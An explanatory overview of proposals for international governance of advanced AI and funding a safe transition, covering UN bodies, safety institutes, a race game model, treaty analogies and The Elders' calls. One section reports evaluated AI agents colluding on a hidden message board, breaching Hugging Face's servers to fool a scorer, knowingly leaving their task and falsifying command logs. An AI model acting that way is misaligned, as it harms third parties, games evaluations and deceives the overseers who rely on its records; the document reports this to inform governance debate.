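# Proposals for governing advanced AI internationally and paying for a safe transition

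## What do international governance and a safe transition mean?

International governance of advanced AI means the institutions, rules and habits of cooperation through which countries jointly deal with the most capable AI systems. Some of it already exists, mostly as reports, meetings and voluntary testing. Since 2023, former heads of government, AI researchers and campaign groups have asked for more, usually a shared institution of some kind. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. A related debate is about how to pay for a *safe transition*, in which the world moves to very capable AI without catastrophe and governments manage the gains and losses. People use both phrases loosely, and two people who both want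 "international governance" may want quite different things.

### Frontier models and who builds them

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year may not qualify next year. A single frontier model can write prose, program and analyse documents. When its developer connects it to tools such as a web browser, it can also work through long tasks with little supervision, and people then call it an agent. *Advanced AI* is a wider term that covers frontier models and the more capable systems that people expect to follow them. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some proposals concern models that companies already sell and others concern only superintelligence, so two proposals may not cover the same systems. Many proposals stem from a worry about *loss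 of control*, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

Very few countries host the developers. The UN's scientific panel on AI counted 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese institutions and 13 from the rest of the world, according to The Indian Express's *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. *Compute*, the processing power used to train or run AI models, is even more concentrated. Of the compute in the 500 largest known clusters, 75% was in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. "Notable" includes many models that fall short of the frontier, so the model count probably understates how concentrated frontier development is in a few countries. The UN panel found that companies from the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, according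 to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

### Where national rules stop

Because development is so concentrated, two governments could in principle regulate nearly every frontier developer. The American government has so far regulated lightly. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release, and it expressly creates no compulsory licence or permit. The European Union and California impose binding duties within their own jurisdictions.

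Most other countries have to deal with models from abroad. In late November 2026, Biometric Update pointed out in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* that a system that a company builds in one country, hosts in another and offers worldwide is subject to different rules in each. If a model's *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) leave the developer's control, nobody can recall them.

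Rules about sale also fail to cover some incidents. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A government review found that the agent had reached no sensitive personal data. OpenAI was still testing the system, so there was no sale in Australia on which an Australian regulator could have set conditions.

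National measures can overshoot, too. Biometric Update reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, another American developer, to block foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a report that their safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for users everywhere, including Americans, for 18 days.

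There is also a shortage of expertise. *Independent evaluation* means having a model tested by people who do not answer to its developer. The UN panel warned that many countries lack the capacity to do this for the most advanced systems, and a law requiring tests is of little use without people who can run them.

### Four things that governance can mean

The mildest form of international governance is shared scientific assessment. Experts from many countries review the evidence and write down what they can agree on, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Governments can then argue from the same facts, but they are not obliged to act on them.

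Common standards are more demanding, since they require governments or technical bodies to agree on definitions, testing methods and perhaps a *capability threshold*, a level of ability in a model that triggers extra duties or a meeting of governments. OpenAI already rates its models against its own "High" and "Critical" thresholds for cybersecurity. With a common standard, a regulator in Nairobi could understand such a rating and compare it with another company's. Many drafts already exist. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), by Rebecca Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, lists the OECD's AI principles, a G7 code of conduct, a set of company commitments from 2024, a UNESCO recommendation on ethics and the technical standards that engineers follow. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the UN to combine these into one common baseline. Even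 a good baseline has a limit. Biometric Update explains that a standard for AI agents can settle how an agent proves its identity and what records it must leave, but not who has to comply, who inspects, or what penalty follows a failure.

*Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For AI, this might mean giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models or sending inspectors into data centres. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what states do with nuclear material. A verification body doesn't need the power to punish, because its job can be limited to reporting what it finds.

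In its most demanding sense, international governance means that an international body could order a company or a state to stop training a model or to withhold it from release. National governments can already do something like this to firms on their own soil, as Anthropic's 18-day shutdown illustrates. Such a power depends on verification, since a body that cannot see inside a project can't reliably tell when to stop it or whether the work has ended. But verification doesn't require the power to stop a project, so a government can consistently back a scientific panel, common tests and even inspectors while refusing to let anyone abroad halt a project at home.

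### The bodies that exist

Several international bodies deal with advanced AI already. None of them can bind a developer.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is limited to assessment. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel states that it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The UN General Assembly created the Panel on 26 August 2025 in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may come from any one country or employer. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and UN staff cannot join. Their main task is to write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and they may add shorter briefs. The Assembly excluded military AI from the remit. More than 2,600 people applied, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026.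 The members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa.

The Panel published its first, preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues record that the co-chairs declined to attach recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. In September the Panel published a brief on an incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the brief's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or ..." an autonomous AI system. The word "reliably" makes this definition wider than the usual one, because a system that humans can control only most of the time would still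 count as a loss of control.

In the same resolution, the General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, while the EU diplomatic service's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) reports more than 170 countries and over 4,200 people. The United States took part at working level. The co-chairs produce a summary of the Dialogue, which the United Nations describes as neither a regulatory nor an enforcement body. A second session will follow in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly can decide in its review of the arrangements whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

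The International AI Safety Report is older than the Panel and covers narrower ground. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 30 nations agreed to have experts write a shared account of the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full report was published in time for a Paris summit in February 2025. In *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the UK government says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content. The UK government commissioned the work, so this assurance is not independent, though an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN oversaw the interim version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out in February 2026, with a secretariat at the UK's AI Security Institute. Bengio chaired the interim report and now also co-chairs the UN Panel, so agreement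 between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than it might seem.

The summits have no treaty or permanent secretariat. The hosts so far are Britain (Bletchley Park, November 2023), South Korea (Seoul, May 2024), France (Paris, February 2025) and India (New Delhi, February 2026). The early summits produced the safety report, the voluntary company commitments of 2024 and a network of testing institutes. Separately, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. At its close on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The closing declaration is a political appeal, not an agreement, as Berliner Zeitung noted in *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.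 In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project that Chinese officials present as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

An *AI security institute*, called a "safety institute" in some countries, is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The institute reports having more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release, but that access depends on the companies' consent. In a report covered by MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, asked for a regulator with the power to compel access. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the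 voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Ten members now form a network of such institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China does not belong. The US commerce secretary announced the network at the Seoul summit, and its experts first met in San Francisco in November 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts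 to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". By July 2026 the network had finished its first guidance for outside evaluators, an early form of common standards on topics such as choosing tests and making results comparable, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The EU does enforce binding duties on developers through its AI Act, but that power comes from EU law and is limited to it.

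### Four purposes of transition money

Calls to fund the transition group together at least four kinds of spending. One is technical safety research, which studies how to make advanced systems do what people intend, notice when they do not, and keep control of them. The results are close to a *global public good*, something that benefits all countries whether or not they paid for it, so the research tends to receive too little money.

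Oversight has running costs that continue whether or not research produces discoveries. Institutes need engineers and compute, panels need secretariats, and an inspectorate would need inspectors. *Safety work* means the research, testing, monitoring and oversight meant to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm.

Poorer countries often ask first for access and expertise. Before the Geneva Dialogue, the UN gathered more than 1,500 written submissions, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Bridgetown was called an AI safety summit, yet its closing call urged investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of the specialised chips that run AI. Guterres has also proposed a capacity fund with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, though Berliner Zeitung reported that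 it had no named donors. Pooling chips does not establish whether a frontier model is safe, but capacity spending does overlap with oversight in language testing. Vukosi Marivate, a member of the UN Panel, said that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, and testing them requires people who know those languages.

The remaining purpose is to support people who lose work. In a statement that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published with its first report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said AI "can displace workers" and "widen inequality" where institutions, skills and data are missing. Retraining and income support belong to tax and welfare policy, and a country could spend generously on both without making any AI system safer.

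The following sections focus on safety research and the running costs of oversight. They also cover capacity-building and lost work where a proposal puts everything into one fund. Two compulsory ways of raising the money recur in the proposals. An *assessed contribution* is a membership payment to an international body, set by a formula. A *levy* is a charge on a defined base, such as revenue, chips or AI use, and governments often reserve the proceeds for a stated purpose. The UN Panel has no such income of its own. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute the rest voluntarily.

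## Which risks are said to need a shared institution?

People who want a shared institution for advanced AI usually reason in four steps. Advanced AI could cause harm that crosses borders and cannot be undone. Companies and states are racing to build it. No racer can safely slow down alone, because the others would continue and gain the advantage. The racers therefore need a common rule and a way to check that everyone follows it. Events in 2026 provided plenty of evidence of cross-border harm and racing, but much less evidence of irreversible harm.

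### Harm across borders and harm beyond repair

Cross-border harm is easy to establish. During an American company's test, the OpenAI agent got into files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal. In Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on development in Africa, argues that countries which build no frontier models may bear a disproportionate share of the fraud, cyberattacks and lost work that such models cause. This is plausible, but he gives no figures.

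The evidence offered for irreversible harm is mostly testimony from people inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). In a post that spread widely, he wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Hours later Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making models pursue the aims people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Common Dreams, an American news and opinion site, also quotes Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, as saying that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones.

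This testimony deserves some weight because these people see unreleased models. But Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and there is no record of past cases to check it against. Colleagues also read the same papers and talk to each other, so their shared worry is weaker evidence than the same worry among independent observers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a nearer and more concrete risk in September. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The damage would cross every border, but people could eventually repair it. When harm is reparable, governments can learn from accidents, compensate victims and tighten the rules afterwards. To prevent irreparable harm, they have to agree on binding rules before the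 first accident, using incomplete evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that advocates cite most often took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into software and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had applied fewer safeguards than it does to its products, to measure what the models could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

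Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the exercises, which made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. Agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave messages in a shared internal software store and reach the internet through it.

Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, later spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

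The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. It had already contacted law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

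From the agents' transcripts, METR concluded in August that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but their written reasoning indicated that they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have raised any score. In July, Fortune (2026) had given a somewhat different explanation, that the agents wanted to look up the answers, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

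Two further findings bear on loss of control. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task but carried on, although a few refused. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized." Agents also learned to falsify the record of the commands they ran, and about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries. All the cases the investigators noticed were small tests aimed at the scorer, not at human overseers, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones.

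The investigation had important limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could redact non-public information. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out three points that a forecast of catastrophe depends on: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read most of the material. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

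The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to trace the causes in training and test whether a developer's fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. Today outsiders can do this only if the company invites them. The investigators stand by their conclusions but admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced how they drafted and edited their report. A body with a right of access wouldn't have to weigh what it reports against the chance of future invitations. This argument for an institution holds even if extinction is very unlikely.

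OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used the same phrase on the blog Planned Obsolescence and added, giving her personal view, that it "might be the last one we get". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all disclosed other hacking incidents since July, so warnings have continued, but nobody can know in advance which incident will be the last that people can contain.

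### The race in numbers

Coxon described companies whose staff fear the technology but are more afraid of slowing down, because a rival company or country could get ahead. Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can drive "a race to the bottom". Anthropic had tried to make companies compete on safety, but he concluded that this was not enough.

A simple game illustrates the trap. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to pace (hold back new capabilities until safeguards catch up) or to race. They compete for gains worth 100 points. If they make the same choice, they get 50 each. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, which has a probability of 5% if both pace, 25% if one races and 40% if both race. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each developer's payoff is its share of the gains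 minus its expected loss from catastrophe, so a lone racer expects 80 − 25 = 55.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 45, B 45 | A −5, B 55 |
| **A races** | A 55, B −5 | A 10, B 10 |

If B paces, A gets 55 by racing and 45 by pacing. If B races, A gets 10 by racing and −5 by pacing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 10 each, although each would get 45 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pace doesn't solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise.

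If both accept a rule against racing, inspectors catch a racer half the time, and the penalty is 40 points, the rule lowers a racer's score by an average of 20 points.

| With the rule | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 45, B 45 | A −5, B 35 |
| **A races** | A 35, B −5 | A −10, B −10 |

Pacing is now better for A whether B paces (45 against 35) or races (−5 against −10). For this to work, the expected penalty must be more than 15 points, the most that either developer can gain by switching from pacing to racing. If inspectors catch only one racer in five, the expected penalty falls to 8 points and both developers go back to racing. If they catch 30% of racers, it is 12 points, and each developer prefers to do whatever the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. False accusations also weaken the deterrent. If inspectors catch half of all racers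 but also penalise an innocent developer one time in five, it shrinks from 20 points to 12.

Inspection can sustain an agreement without penalties if it detects cheating before the cheater gains much of a lead. If A quickly sees that B has started to race, A can start racing too, and B's brief advantage disappears. B then has to choose between 45 points for keeping the agreement and close to 10 for breaking it.

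### Where the game misleads

Real races have more than two players. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to be about as capable as its July agents soon. If a third developer stays outside the rule and races, the risk stays high however carefully A and B behave, and the penalties on them push customers towards the outsider. Because compute is concentrated in the United States and China, few players are at the frontier for now, but this does less to stop last year's capabilities from spreading.

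The players may be companies or states. American law could supply the penalty in a race between two American companies without an international body, so the argument for a shared institution depends on a race between states. Ohemeng-Boamah describes one in which Washington fears that binding limits would weaken American firms while China advances, and Beijing has strategic reasons to resist rules that others wrote. He thinks this mistrust strengthens the case for internationally verified standards. It does make verification more valuable, but it also makes each side less willing to admit inspectors.

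The table puts both developers in the same position. In practice, a developer with a wide lead can pause for a while and still be ahead, whereas one that is behind may see a joint pause as a rule that keeps it there. Countries without frontier developers have no part in this choice, yet they would suffer from a catastrophe. Two leading powers could make a deal that suits them both but carries a level of risk that everyone else would reject, which is a reason to give other countries a say.

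The game changes most with how dangerous each developer thinks AI is. A developer who thinks catastrophe is impossible expects 50 points whether both race or both pace, so it gains nothing from a rule. A developer who puts the loss at 300 points instead of 100 would pace even if the other raced, because it would expect −55 points from pacing and −70 from racing. With these numbers, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does only if the loss is below 150 points. Between 150 and 200, each developer would pace if it were sure the other would. The claim that nobody gains by slowing down alone thus fits people who think the danger is serious but not overwhelming. Someone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction and keeps building needs a further reason, such as a belief that less careful rivals would build the same thing anyway.

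There is also direct evidence that a leading company can slow down by itself for some weeks. After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and OpenAI wrote of "significant cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI paused after its own systems had failed, when it needed time for repairs, so the pause is weak evidence of whether a company would hold back for a year while its rivals moved ahead.

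In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call to pace development. Altman's promise to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees is a stronger commitment than an endorsement, because outsiders could tell whether he had kept it. Other chief executives have since been less supportive, according to Common Dreams.

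### Yann LeCun and the engineering reading

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Unlike them, he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents, Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). He says the agents did what their developers had asked, that the sandboxes (isolated computers meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly said OpenAI's management was responsible for the attack.

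OpenAI's own account supports much of this. The company had systems that monitor a model's written reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors, which it improved with the benefit of hindsight, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, the settings OpenAI uses for its public products made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed several warning signs. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet.

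LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is weaker. OpenAI had asked them to solve exercises on their own, and many of the agents wrote that they were leaving that task. The sandbox wasn't simply careless work either, since OpenAI had tested it and the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. Unauthorised communication between agents had also become more frequent during a training run that fed into the main model.

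Even if LeCun is right about the cause, a preventable failure at one of the world's leading developers is still an argument for ordinary rules, such as security standards, mandatory monitoring and liability for damage. National governments can impose most of those. The case for a shared institution gets stronger if stronger models make such failures harder to prevent, which LeCun doubts. He said in January that systems built on language models cannot predict the consequences of their actions, and that making them bigger will not produce human-level intelligence, according to The Indian Express' *‘Godfather of AI’ Yann LeCun calls AGI overrated*. The July attack partly supports his view, because the agents were trying to get around a check that did not exist. But hundreds of them divided up the work and achieved things that no single agent could have managed, which is hard to reconcile with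 an inability to plan.

In January LeCun said that "capture and centralised control of AI is the biggest danger", because a few companies would then filter most of what people read. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports a related worry, that large companies could shape regulation to keep newcomers out. Anyone designing an institution should take this worry seriously, since rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect those companies. LeCun has an interest in the matter because he is building a new company, AMI Labs, but Amodei and Altman run established ones, so their motives don't settle who is right.

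### Harms that talk of extinction leaves out

In IPS Journal, Gabriela Ramos, a former chief of staff at the OECD, criticizes the UN Security Council's September briefing on AI for leaving out work, inequality and the concentration of wealth, areas where AI already affects people's lives. Apart from member states' representatives, she notes, the speakers were technology executives and Bengio, with no women and no one from civil society or the Global South. Ramos thinks that focusing on the technology and how to fix it hides the economic structures behind many of the problems.

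One Security Council meeting is weak evidence that extinction has displaced all other concerns. Ramos accepts that the Council's peace and security mandate narrowed the discussion, and in the UN's consultation before the Geneva Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building above safety. Still, the Council attracts more attention than a consultation, and the people invited to speak there influence which harms governments treat as urgent.

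Ramos does want an international body, with mandatory risk registries, an emergency mechanism and evaluations that consider AI's effects on people. Her own example suggests that economic harm can have the same structure as the race. In 2021 governments agreed through the OECD on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, because a country that taxes less can attract profits from its neighbours. She says the effort unravelled when the United States withdrew in 2025. Any country tempted to tax less is in A's position, and the agreement had no penalty strong enough to keep its most important member in.

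Franzen, a technology journalist, worries less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to "oppress, hurt and kill" others. That danger also crosses borders, but inspectors who look only for signs of loss of control could miss it. A government that used AI to oppress people would have a vote in the institution.

Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), a formal letter of papal teaching, starts from human dignity and addresses the safeguarding of the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the Catholic Church's classic text on labour and capital. The date places AI alongside the social upheaval of industrialisation. Ohemeng-Boamah summarises the letter as a call for responsibility, transparency and governance, with technology in the service of humanity. This argument does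 not depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction, so it would hold even if LeCun proved entirely right. For the same reason, it does not single out frontier models or show that governance has to be international, since a national labour law could also serve human dignity.

### Nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, pandemics and ozone

Ohemeng-Boamah grants that AI differs from nuclear, chemical, biological and environmental dangers, but argues that even rival powers built shared standards and verification in those fields. This is evidence that cooperation is possible. It doesn't show whether AI is dangerous in the same way, and the answer differs for each comparison.

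The nuclear comparison fits the rivalry between states. A few states hold most of the capability, the worst outcome is irreversible, and enemies have still found it in their interest to accept limits. But a nuclear weapon does harm when somebody decides to use it, whereas loss of control of an AI could begin in a developer's own test, as the July attack did, and could hurt the developer first. This ought to make restraint easier, because whoever races ahead is also a likely victim. Agreeing on the danger is harder, though, because no event has settled the argument about AI. The world had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki well before the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957.

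Chemical weapons are closer to AI in one respect, because the chemicals behind them have peaceful uses and private companies make them in ordinary factories. The treaty that bans the weapons lets the industry keep operating, and most advocates of AI rules want the same for AI. Negotiators could list the dangerous substances in advance, but nobody can yet write such a list for AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. OpenAI had not planned for agents to organise themselves on a message board, and its security leaders did not understand what was happening when they first dealt with the damage in early July. A chemical weapon also kills within a limited area and does not try to evade its owner.

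AI risks most resemble pandemics in their speed and in the difficulty of getting early warning. An outbreak in one country quickly threatens others, and a government that reports it early risks travel bans and lost trade. AI companies have a similar reason to keep quiet, which is why the investigators at OpenAI worried about discouraging disclosure. But pandemics usually have no manufacturer who profits from a more dangerous strain, so the comparison supports rapid reporting and joint emergency response more than it supports limits on development. Epidemiologists can also use a long historical record to estimate how often pandemics occur, whereas no such record exists for a figure like Hubinger's.

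The ozone layer is the most hopeful comparison. A few companies made the chemicals that damaged it, the harm was global, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before the worst had happened. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which worked like the penalty in the game above. That agreement was easier to reach than one on AI would be, for two reasons. Scientists could measure the damage, and had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica two years earlier. Manufacturers could also sell substitutes that cooled refrigerators just as well, whereas a less capable AI model is not an equivalent substitute because buyers pay for capability.

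## What have former presidents and prime ministers called for?

In May 2023 The Elders, the best-known group of former leaders, called for a new international AI safety agency modelled on the treaty that limits nuclear weapons and on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Elders (2024) describe themselves as independent global leaders who work for peace, justice, human rights and a sustainable planet. Nelson Mandela founded the group in 2007. Most members are former heads of state or government, including Mary Robinson of Ireland, Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway and the current chair, Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Others, such as the former UN secretary-general Ban Ki-moon, ran international organisations. Since 2023 the group's statements on AI have become more urgent but less specific about the institution it wants.

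### An agency by treaty

The Elders wrote in 2023 that without global regulation, the pace of progress in AI "poses an existential threat to humanity". They warned of accidental nuclear launches, engineered pandemics, misuse by terrorists and governments, and dangers to democracy and human rights. They noted that the heads of AI companies admitted that nobody fully understood the systems their companies were building. The group concluded that the industry could not regulate itself and that governments should not repeat the permissive approach they had taken to the internet.

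Under their plan, a country or group of countries would first ask the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission draft a treaty establishing the agency. The Commission is a UN body of 34 legal experts who prepare treaties for governments to negotiate. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so a few middle-sized states could start the process even if the United States and China objected.

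Getting the right countries to join a treaty is harder than starting one. The UN General Assembly asked the International Law Commission to consider an international criminal court in 1989 and received a draft statute in 1994. The court began work in 2002, and the United States, China and Russia have never become members. An AI agency would be of little use if it took 13 years to set up and did not include the United States and China, which have almost all the frontier developers.

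The nuclear treaty also rests on an unequal bargain. Five states may keep their weapons, while the others renounce them, accept inspections and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. The Elders' call for poorer countries to share in AI's benefits resembles that last part. They did not say whether some countries would be allowed to build AI that others had to forgo, as the five are allowed nuclear weapons. Most governments would probably object if the United States and China could keep building frontier models while everyone else promised not to, but a ban on everyone would require those two to give up their lead.

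### Smaller requests in 2024

In February 2024 The Elders and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published an open letter about existential threats, including AI. The institute counts 2,672 signatories. The letter was part of a campaign for what The Elders call long-view leadership, in which leaders think beyond the next election, base decisions on scientific evidence and listen to the people affected, even when this harms vested interests. These are general principles of governing, and a leader could agree with all of them without doing anything about AI.

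In June, a few weeks after companies and governments had again made voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit, Robinson, who then chaired The Elders, said she wanted "binding, globally agreed regulations". She welcomed the cooperation between the United States and China at the summit, and The Elders repeated their call for an international safety body. She also found the EU's AI Act and a California bill, SB 1047, encouraging. California's governor vetoed the bill that September.

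Robinson had hoped for "bold and ambitious recommendations" from an advisory body that the UN secretary-general had appointed, but its September 2024 report did not recommend an agency. On 21 October The Elders welcomed the report's more modest idea that the UN play a "connecting role" among existing efforts. They urged governments to carry out the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that UN members had adopted the month before, especially its plans for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. They still wrote of an existential threat and of "enforceable regulation", but they no longer asked for an agency.

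The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue ten months later. This is weak evidence that The Elders have influence, because governments had already put both ideas into the Compact before the group endorsed them. The change of course is still defensible, because negotiators need some agreement on the facts before they can write a treaty, and a panel can supply it. But neither body can compel developers to do anything, and compelling them was the whole purpose of the 2023 proposal.

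### The declaration with Yoshua Bengio

The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026) is a declaration that five Elders, including Santos and Robinson, signed on 27 March 2026 with eleven other people, most of them academics. Its signatories include Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Maria Ressa. The signatories identified three urgent areas: the military use of commercial AI, surveillance and other threats to human rights, and the electricity and water that data centres consume.

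The declaration does not use the word "existential" or mention loss of control. The closest it comes is a warning that biological, chemical and nuclear risks "could be catastrophic". The signatories wanted "AI safety" to be understood more broadly, so that it covers social, political and economic effects. The declaration probably kept to harms that all of them accept because their concerns differ. Bengio and Russell have warned for years that AI could escape human control, while Kate Crawford and Lucy Suchman are known mainly for criticising what AI companies and armies do now.

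The declaration, issued a little over three months before the UN's own Dialogue first met in Geneva, calls for a "more inclusive global dialogue" with an essential role for the UN. Two of its signatories, Bengio and Ressa, also belong to the UN Panel, which may not prescribe policy. Signing let them state views they must keep out of the Panel's reports, but it also gives critics a reason to question the reports' neutrality.

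The signatories reject three excuses for not regulating: that the technology moves too fast, that companies will regulate themselves, and that competition between countries matters more than public safety. They call all three misleading but don't explain why. The third is the most important to answer, because a government that restrains only its own developers may leave its citizens in almost as much danger from AI developed elsewhere. The declaration says AI is "not a race between a handful of countries or companies", but this seems to express a hope rather than describe the current situation.

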